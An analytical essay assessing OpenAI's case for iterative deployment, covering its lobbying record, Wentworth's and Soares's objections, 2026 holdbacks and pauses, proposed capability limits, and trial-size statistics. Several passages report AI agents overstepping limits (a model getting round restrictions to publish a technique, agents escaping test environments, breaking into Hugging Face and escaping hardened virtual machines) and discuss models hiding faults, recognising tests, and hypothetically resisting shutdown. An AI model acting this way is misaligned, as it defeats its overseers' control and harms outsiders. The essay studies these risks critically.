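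A company can consistently want strict rules for dangerous systems and light ones for chatbots, but light rules for chatbots are at odds with the adaptation argument, which is that institutions should practise while the systems are weak. A regulator that has never audited a chatbot has to learn how on a system that might be dangerous, and a legislature that waits for such a system before writing any rules may well be too late.

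The exception doesn't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because that bill covered only models more powerful than nearly everything then on the market. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* reports that the company then lobbied Newsom for the veto, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state doing the regulating.

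That's a respectable reason, because the people who know most about biological weapons and foreign hackers work for the federal government, and a company facing fifty different state laws might spend more effort on paperwork than on safety. But in 2024 there was no such federal law, and none was close to passing. OpenAI was also becoming less keen on federal rules. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to the *Washington Post*.

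Because of the veto, safety duties that would have begun in January 2025 under SB 1047 began a year later under SB 53, without the audits. If ChatGPT's launch gave the public a head start of about six months, the veto set California back by twice that. OpenAI isn't solely to blame, since Meta, Google and several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom made the decision. Still, it's odd to justify releasing a system partly because it gives governments time to regulate, and then to lobby against a regulation with no replacement on the way. OpenAI therefore can't blame the failure of premise 4 entirely on slow governments, though its lobbying doesn't make the adaptation argument false.

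OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. It also wanted Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal law existed. By September it wanted mandatory federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and called this "reverse federalism". Supporters of SB 1047 had made a similar argument two years earlier.

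That month OpenAI also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside reviews. OpenAI had called such audits important more than three and a half years earlier.

Critics doubt that the company means it. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* describes a "deep chasm" between OpenAI's rhetoric and its lobbying record. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes his support as personal and denies that the company has given money to any such group. This may well be true, but a legislator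 deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill will probably worry more about the money than about who gave it.

Lehane gives a better explanation for the change. He admits that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four California bills it was now backing, and says it reconsidered after a recent jump in AI's capabilities. A company should change its position when the facts change. The legislature had already passed all four bills when OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement carried less risk for the company. But Newsom could still have vetoed them, as he had vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI asked him to.

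## Does learning by release still work as systems grow more capable?

When users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT was flattering them, OpenAI restored an older version within days. Learning by release works fairly well for faults like this that people can see and a company can reverse. It may work much worse for a system that hides its faults or does damage nobody can undo. Premise 1 is that capability rises in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next, and premise 6 is that the developer changes course when the balance shifts. Both were tested hardest in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to hold models back.

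### How trial and error can fail

Engineers mostly make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the ways it could fail. Two were already well known. Capability might jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right the first time, or a system might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth thought trial and error could also fail for more mundane reasons.

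One is that people stop seeing the faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his screen. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the program reporting its errors, so he sees fewer of them while the software gets worse. Wentworth thinks RLHF does much the same to language models, because it trains them towards answers in which people notice nothing wrong. ChatGPT's milder flattery, which lasted for months after OpenAI withdrew the absurd kind, is a small example.

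Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible", which seems too strong for a method that roughly halved how often GPT-3 made things up in tasks like summarising. But he expects RLHF to fix some problems at first, and worries that the remaining ones will become harder to see.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and publishes the plans. Nobody realises until later that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. OpenAI made a less dramatic mistake of this kind when its investigators searched conversations for fraud and propaganda but not for users in distress. OpenAI could start looking for distress later, but nobody could recall the published plans.

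Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the harm it did to people showed up only after decades of large-scale use. This example is awkward for both sides, because a laboratory test would have missed the problem, but learning about it through release meant poisoning a great many people.

Nate Soares made a simpler objection in his 2023 comments on Altman's draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He didn't think releasing weak systems would help with the problems he expected humanity to have only one chance to solve. Suppose an AI would resist being switched off, but only if it was likely to succeed. Versions too weak to succeed would let themselves be switched off, and their developer would collect years of reassuring evidence. The first version likely to succeed would also be the first to resist, so the earlier evidence would be nearly worthless,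 even if capability had risen smoothly.

Developers can still learn some things before release. They can put a model in a staged situation where it could apparently misbehave without being caught, and see what it does. But the test is informative only if the model can't detect that the situation is staged.

### Does capability rise smoothly?

Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's assumption of continuous progress, but in 2025 he agreed that iterative deployment was helpful for the systems of the time, given proper precautions. He worried that precautions that worked for one model might fail for the next, just when the next became capable enough for the failure to matter. He also warned that people who refuse to respond to exponential growth "too early" will respond too late. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to act, it has to start when the ability is at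 an eighth of the dangerous level, when people calling for action will look silly, as OpenAI did over GPT-2.

OpenAI's own figures now give some support to both sides. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report, gives the main numbers. Each score is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a score of *L* typically gives a probability of *e*^−*L* to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The third column below uses that formula.

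| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving hard mathematical problems one after another |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The scores improved modestly, but the abilities that came with them were very different. OpenAI's researchers watched a model solve problems they had been thinking about for years, though nobody had trained it specifically for them. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the range shown in the last row. He wrote that he didn't know what they would be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

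So premise 1 seems roughly true of the score but doubtful for the abilities that matter. Someone who tracked perplexity would have known that a new ability was coming, but not which one. Pachocki also expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. That would undermine the staged tests that might otherwise answer Soares. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, the institute Soares used to run, criticises OpenAI's plan for relying on unproven assumptions and says OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them, which it hasn't yet done for premise 1.

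A jump in capability can cause trouble without being enormous. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, and judged the model's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of trend. A hospital that had planned its security repairs around the trend would have been about seven months late.

### OpenAI's best reply

OpenAI's most persuasive defence is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier, but this one kept looking for ways round it, a problem the company's existing tests had missed.

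OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

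This is a good but limited answer to Wentworth. Use revealed a fault that tests had missed, and the developer fixed it before many people had access. The developer probably couldn't have found the fault by replaying old chatbot conversations, because users don't leave a chatbot to work alone for days.

However, the users were OpenAI's own staff. The company called the episode iterative deployment, but it is much closer to what Mowshowitz calls closed iterative deployment, which he thinks can responsibly go faster because the developer has better options if something goes wrong. If a small, monitored trial finds the faults that tests miss, developers have a reason to run such trials and less reason to give a new system to everyone at once.

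Even this trial had a consequence OpenAI couldn't reverse. The model got around restrictions and published a technique on a public website, although it had been instructed to post its results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the technique to set records in a contest for training small language models. The technique was harmless and arguably helped the other contestants, but a dangerous one could have spread just as fast.

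*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers a more ambitious kind of iteration, in which developers would start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction completely. The author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, though the idea is attractive because a mistake in an AI that lets people fix it is usually survivable.

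### Why Sutskever changed his mind

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, offered a different defence of gradual release. The Decoder describes the plan of his company, Safe Superintelligence, as a "straight shot", in which it would do its research in seclusion until the system was safe. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance".

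His reason was that people find powerful AI very hard to imagine, including most of the people who work on it. He compared this to trying to imagine being old and frail when you're young. He thought people would learn less from reading an essay about what AI will do than from watching an AI do it, so "you've got to be showing the thing". He predicted that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to act, fierce competitors would cooperate on safety, and AI companies would become much more paranoid.

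Sutskever's change of view is stronger evidence than another endorsement from Altman, because Sutskever's company had no product to defend and the change was inconvenient for its plan. He said only that it might affect what the company did. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, since he pictures superintelligence as something like a very able 15-year-old who still has to learn each job.

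But most of his reasoning supports the adaptation argument rather than the learning argument. He wanted people to see what was coming, and a convincing public demonstration might show them much of that without giving everyone access. His prediction about paranoia held up well in 2026, though much of the persuasion came from accidents inside the laboratories.

Patel himself argued for learning from use, saying he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. That's a strong argument for expecting real use to help with AI too. But a plane crash leaves people able to improve the next plane, while a failure of a more capable AI system might do too much damage for people to correct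 it afterwards. An AI system may also notice that it's being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

### Deciding when to stop

Mowshowitz thinks releasing models step by step is a good strategy only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. OpenAI's main tool for this is its Preparedness Framework, which it first wrote in 2023. A model with "High" capability in any area the framework covers needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so a Critical finding can interrupt work on a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

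Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets from only a general goal.

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back a model in 2026, Anthropic in April and OpenAI in the summer. Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

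| Date in 2026 | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on its Astra model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a slowdown in frontier training |
| By 11 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
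| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes stronger containment and the return to frontier training |
| 5 November | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers |

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had placed every earlier model at High or below. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, tightened security around the stored model, and stopped any work on Astra that lacked the new controls. Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. One was the findings about Astra, and the other was that OpenAI's own agents had recently broken into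 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The slowdown didn't keep Astra from the public for long. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the warning. Its safeguards may well have been good enough by then, or further tests may have been reassuring, and the framework allows release in either case. But five weeks is a short time to become confident about a model that might be able to break into hardened systems by itself.

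At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision within a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by late November.

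OpenAI had meanwhile paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Before resuming frontier training, it had its strongest models attack the barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI returned to the kind of restricted release it had used for GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find software flaws and develop fixes within limits set by security researchers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused.

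### The proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence could exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each capability threshold.

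The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a common measure of progress. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there were no limits.

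That's a bit harsh for an opening proposal, but the choice of measure also causes problems. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than equally capable models from OpenAI. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per word or per character on the same text. A text-prediction score still wouldn't reflect abilities that a model gains from later training, which is presumably why Pachocki wanted the limits to use other measurements too.

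Sutskever had said a year earlier that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. When Amodei called in September for slower progress, the leaders of rival companies agreed on the general idea, but they still had no deal that would stop any of them.

### Is this the change of course that OpenAI promised?

In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. It also said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and restricting GPT-6 Cyber fit both statements well. In 2025 OpenAI had also suggested limiting a model to trusted users as one possible response.

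OpenAI also did better than some critics had feared. In 2023 Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared it to an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a crisis. He worried that OpenAI's finances would bias it towards waiting for a final, apocalyptic proof that never arrived. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it couldn't rule out a danger, which is a much lower standard than proof.

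Pausing training departs from the original argument, which was about when to release models. OpenAI's promise also covered only deployment. If a model is dangerous while still in the laboratory, no decision about its release will deal with the danger. By pausing, OpenAI came closer to Alexander's view that the pace of research matters as well as the pace of release.

The company has also changed its account of how society gets time to prepare. In 2023 it said early release would provide that time. In a June 2026 plan quoted by The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow frontier development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". The November essay goes further and calls for safeguards before each new level of capability. That is much closer to Joshua Achiam's 2019 preference for making systems safe before anyone used them than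 to releasing them and learning from their use how to make them safe.

OpenAI could fairly reply that it was still moving in steps and had learned from experience that the steps now needed more protection. It is good to change an argument because of evidence, but the new position gives up much of what made the old one distinctive.

The pauses also leave the hardest part of premise 6 untested. They lasted weeks, not years, and research inside OpenAI continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, the month of the first slowdown, and that the computing power had "moved rather than stopped". Some of that work was presumably on safety, but the June plan also set the goal of building an automated AI researcher, which would make later pauses more important and harder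 to keep.

None of the pauses so far was a response to the race itself, which OpenAI listed as a danger in 2023. Instead, companies have asked others to restrain them. Altman told reporters in July that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki called racing at all costs absurd, given the stakes. That same week a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A company can sincerely believe the race is too dangerous and still keep racing, but premise 6 holds only if a developer will stop.

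### Harm before release, and the growing gap

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped the company's test environments, and in the Hugging Face case they damaged an outsider's security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to find out how well they could hack.

Delaying a public release would have protected nobody, because these accidents happened before any release. The argument for learning by release assumes that private testing carries little risk and that people are exposed to a system when it is released. That's roughly true of a chatbot, because a bad answer in a laboratory doesn't reach the public. But an agent with access to computers can do harm during testing. It may even be more dangerous then than after release, since models in development may not have finished their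 safety training. OpenAI learned from these accidents, but people outside the company bore some of the risk without having used its product or agreed to anything.

Holding models back also weakens the argument that releasing them helps society adapt. In 2024, Altman defended iterative deployment by warning against building "AGI in a basement" while the world carried on unaware, as Fortune (2024) reported. By that standard, every unreleased model brings that situation a little closer. At the time of the July report, still only some OpenAI staff could use the company's long-running model, which had solved its geometry problem about two months earlier. A minister who tried ChatGPT that month would have got a misleading impression of what AI could do.

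OpenAI has reduced this gap somewhat by telling people about models they can't use. Its warning about Astra and its perplexity figures are much better than saying nothing. But if Sutskever is right that people have to see AI working before they take it seriously, announcements are a poor substitute for letting people use the models.

Restricted release can still help society adapt if the right people get access. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. This is Toner's adaptation buffer applied to cybersecurity, and it makes more sense than giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. It depends on including the volunteers who maintain widely used software as well as large companies with security departments. Restricted release would work less well for AI's effects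 on schools and jobs, because almost everyone has to prepare for those.

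## What evidence would show the argument to be wrong?

Altman has described the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents as lessons. He may have been right, but it's hard to think of an incident he couldn't have described that way. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it was open to being wrong about both the course of progress and its own approach, but it didn't say what would change its mind.

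### Why the argument is hard to refute

A release seems to have been a good idea whether or not users find a fault afterwards, because OpenAI counts a fault as learning, and the system looks safe if nobody finds one.

An observation supports a claim only if it's more likely when the claim is true than when it's false. So if finding faults is evidence for releasing early, finding none must be at least weak evidence against it.

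The argument is easier to test if we take its premises separately. A serious fault that testers missed supports premise 2, that real use shows what testing misses, but counts against premise 3, that early harm is limited and reversible. An uneventful release supports premise 3 and counts against premise 2. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of the first case. OpenAI said that it had learned a number of lessons from the launch, and also that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Anyone who cites those lessons in support of premise 2 should also count the harm against premise 3.

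No amount of harm would by itself disprove premise 6, that the developer will change course when the balance shifts, because *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets no numerical threshold for that shift. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, asked for "trigger-action plans" stating in advance what would activate OpenAI's commitments and what it would then do. He compared this to an oil company binding itself to change at exactly 1.5°C of warming, and set himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

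OpenAI had the Preparedness Framework, but it still had no threshold for an unsafe race or for social disruption. Its proposed limits on superintelligence are similarly vague. Altman wrote that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. He didn't say whose confidence would count, and a company that badly wants to release a model may easily become confident.

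MIRI objects that OpenAI's account implies that the only meaningful evidence about alignment comes from building more frontier models. If so, nobody could test the strategy without continuing it. MIRI rightly points out that people can also test theories against what they have already observed. Its example is that the last 50,000 years of life on Earth suggest that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. That's a reason for caution, but it's much too general to settle whether a particular chatbot should go on sale.

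OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment makes sense only if certain claims about the world are true. People can test those claims, though no observation can make the policy itself false.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a prediction made beforehand, a way to measure the result, a threshold for failure, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One of Altman's forecasts shows what goes wrong without them. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese by 凤凰网, he said he had been wrong about the speed, because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways.

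Altman deserves credit for saying so, but his forecast had no date or measure, so nobody can tell how wrong it was. He also said he was rather glad of this inertia because it would make the transition smoother. Early release was supposed to make the transition smooth, but here he attributed the smoothness to people's habits. Without a comparison, OpenAI could easily have counted the same slow change as a success for its strategy.

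A better test of premise 2 might be for OpenAI to give its next major model to 10,000 users for a month before the full release. OpenAI would predict in advance that this trial will miss at least a quarter of the serious faults that come to light in the six months after the release. Outside reviewers would decide which faults are serious. If the trial missed only 5% of them, the premise would have failed for that model. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance is better than choosing a more sensible one after the results are known.

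OpenAI could do this fairly easily. It already forecasts how often some faults will occur and checks the forecasts after release, and in November 2026 it said it was bringing in outside researchers from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models, 凤凰网 reported.

The table suggests a test for each premise.

| Premise | What it predicts | What would count against it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
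| 1. Capability rises in small steps | Safeguards built for one model mostly work on the next | Old safeguards fail, or a major ability appears that nobody forecast | Try the old safeguards on the new model before changing them, and score published forecasts of its abilities |
| 2. Real use shows faults that testing misses | Many serious faults appear only after full release | A limited trial catches nearly all of them | The share of serious faults that a trial of 10,000 users would have caught |
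| 3. Early harm is limited and reversible | Developers fix faults before many people suffer lasting harm | Serious injuries continue long after the first warnings | The time from discovery to fix, and the number of people hurt in between |
| 4. Society uses the time | Defences are working before stronger systems arrive | Defences arrive after the systems they were meant for | The time from a capability's release to a working defence, in places with early and late access |
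| 5. Release buys more preparation than it costs | Rivals' plans change by less than the head start the public gains | Rivals bring dangerous systems forward by more than that | Rivals' dated plans, spending and testing times before and after a launch |
| 6. The developer changes course | The developer slows or stops when harm passes a stated level | Harm passes that level and releases continue as before | A published threshold, with an outside judge |

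Some of these measures already distinguish good results from bad ones. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update about five days after its rollout began, but took about seven months to release its main repair for users in distress. Suppose a fault seriously harms one in a million of a chatbot's 400 million weekly users each week. It would harm about 290 people in five days and 12,000 in thirty weeks.

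The developer shouldn't decide when it discovered a fault, though, because a company that wants a good score can always say the early complaints were too vague to count.

Premise 5 is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without the launch. Even a company that published everything it knew could only partly answer that.

### How many users does it take to find a fault?

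If a fault affects a share *p* of users, each user has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping it. The chance that all *n* users in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are realistic values of *p*. ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm these users, but a developer has to observe such users before it can find out how its model responds to them.

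| Share of users affected | Chance of at least one case among 1,000 users | Among 10,000 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.15% | 78% | over 99.9% | 2,000 |
| 0.07% | 50% | 99.9% | 4,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 3 million |

The last column is roughly three divided by *p*, which is the rule of thumb from drug trials turned round.

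A trial of 10,000 people would almost certainly have included someone with signs of psychosis or mania, but one case is easy to dismiss as a fluke. *Safety and Tolerability of Mass Diethylcarbamazine and Albendazole Administration*, a Kenyan study of a treatment for a parasitic disease, says it takes at least three cases to alert researchers to a problem. With 10,000 users, the chance of seeing at least three cases is 97% for a sign found in 0.07% of users, but only 8% for a fault that affects one in 10,000.

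Researchers need even more people to study a problem than to see it once. According to the protocol for *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, about 3,800 patients would probably be enough to see one bad reaction if such reactions occur at a rate of 0.079%. The study's target is 20,000 patients, partly to estimate the rate more precisely.

Drug regulators accept much smaller trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline for drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under it, companies usually need to test a drug on about 1,500 people, with about 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and 100 for a year. The agency doesn't expect such trials to describe harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

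A developer can find common faults, such as false answers and flattery, without a mass release. Even finding a one-in-a-million fault takes about 3 million users, less than 0.4% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. The developer could admit 10,000 people, then 100,000, then 3 million, and look for rarer faults at each step. If it admitted all 800 million at once, a one-in-a-million fault would affect about 800 people.

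A mass release is harder to replace when the fault depends on who the users are, as with foreign hackers, or on what they do together. For example, a school can't learn how to set homework when chatbots are widely used if only two of its pupils have one.

The formula also assumes that a fault shows up during the trial and that somebody notices it. If a chatbot feeds a delusion only after three months of daily conversation, a one-month trial can't reveal it, however many users it has. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* makes a similar point about drug trials, which have difficulty finding delayed effects and effects of long use. The European guideline's year-long group partly addresses this problem, but it could easily miss rare harms. If none of its 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year could still be as high as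 3%.

People also have to report what happens to them, and someone experiencing a delusion is unlikely to press a thumbs-down button. If only a share *r* of cases reaches the developer, *p* in the formula becomes *r* × *p*. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 is almost certain to appear among 10,000 users, but if only 5% of those affected report it, the developer has a 39% chance of receiving even one report. Voluntary reports are therefore a poor guide to how common a problem is, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against using them to estimate frequency.

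Numbers don't help a developer that measures the wrong thing, either, as OpenAI found with its small trial of the flattering update.

The hardest harms to detect are those that people also suffer without a chatbot. To detect them, researchers need to compare large groups of people who do and don't use one. Suppose 0.07% of people who don't use a chatbot show signs of psychosis or mania, and using one doubles that rate. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a study would need about 34,000 people in each group. If chatbot use raises the rate by only a tenth, the study would need about 2.4 million in each.

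This may be the best statistical argument for giving a chatbot to millions of people, but it favours a staggered release. If everyone gets the chatbot on the same day, there is nobody without it to compare them with.

### When some people get access before others

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives one group access and not another, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They usually compare how much each group changed. If Italian programmers' output falls from 100 to 97 while French programmers' output rises from 100 to 103, researchers estimate that the event lowered Italian output by 6 points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

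Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 was a fairly good natural experiment. It came without warning, and the regulator acted because of privacy concerns rather than economic conditions. At least three groups of researchers have studied it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before Italy's block on ChatGPT and the four after it began. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code, although they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block. They may have been losing time on faulty answers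 that they couldn't recognise, or the chatbot may have been a distraction.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users and found that Italian output fell by around half for two working days, then recovered. Their 2024 paper, which replaced it, used a new sample and new measures and found no overall effect. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the finding changed so much between the two versions.

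Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, access to ChatGPT raised productivity most among less experienced programmers. They think the earlier study covered too few days, since software projects go through cycles of design, testing and feedback.

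That's plausible, but one of their results is puzzling. They report that restoring access raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. They appear to compare the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. The increase may reflect people catching up, growing use of ChatGPT, or something unrelated.

The third group looked at finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The number of forecasts fell more among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI's help, which makes it more likely that the block caused the drop.

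An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. The exposed companies' shares also didn't noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have worried more about future regulation than about losing ChatGPT for a month.

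All three groups studied a block that Italians could get round with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that many did. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also kept working. Losing all such tools could therefore have a larger effect than the groups measured.

The bigger limitation is that these studies measured how useful ChatGPT was, while OpenAI's argument is about safety and preparation. If analysts' forecasts get worse when they lose a tool, the analysts had come to rely on it, but they may have been no better prepared for stronger AI. The result on new programming languages comes closest to premise 4, because it suggests that access helped some people learn. A month was also too short to show how schools would adapt or whether heavy users would become less isolated. The block can't test premise 5, because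 OpenAI and its rivals kept developing models during it.

Other comparisons would be more relevant. Researchers could check whether American school districts that blocked ChatGPT in early 2023 were slower to write rules and change their exams than districts that didn't. Those districts chose to block it, though, so they may have differed in other ways, and their pupils could still use it at home. In cybersecurity, researchers could check whether organisations with early access to GPT-6 Cyber fix their software faster than similar organisations without it.

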